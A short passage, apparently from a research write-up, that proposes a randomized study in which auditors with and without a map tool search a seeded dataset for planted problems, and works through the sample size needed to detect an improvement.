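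A better study would randomly assign auditors to two groups and give both the same seeded dataset and the same number of hours. One group would have a map, search and a list of documents, and the other would have only search and the list. This study would need far more people than the auditing game had. If the map raised the share of auditors who found a planted problem from 50 to 80 percent, it would take about 40 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Planting several unrelated problems in the dataset would reduce that number, because each auditor would then provide more than one result.
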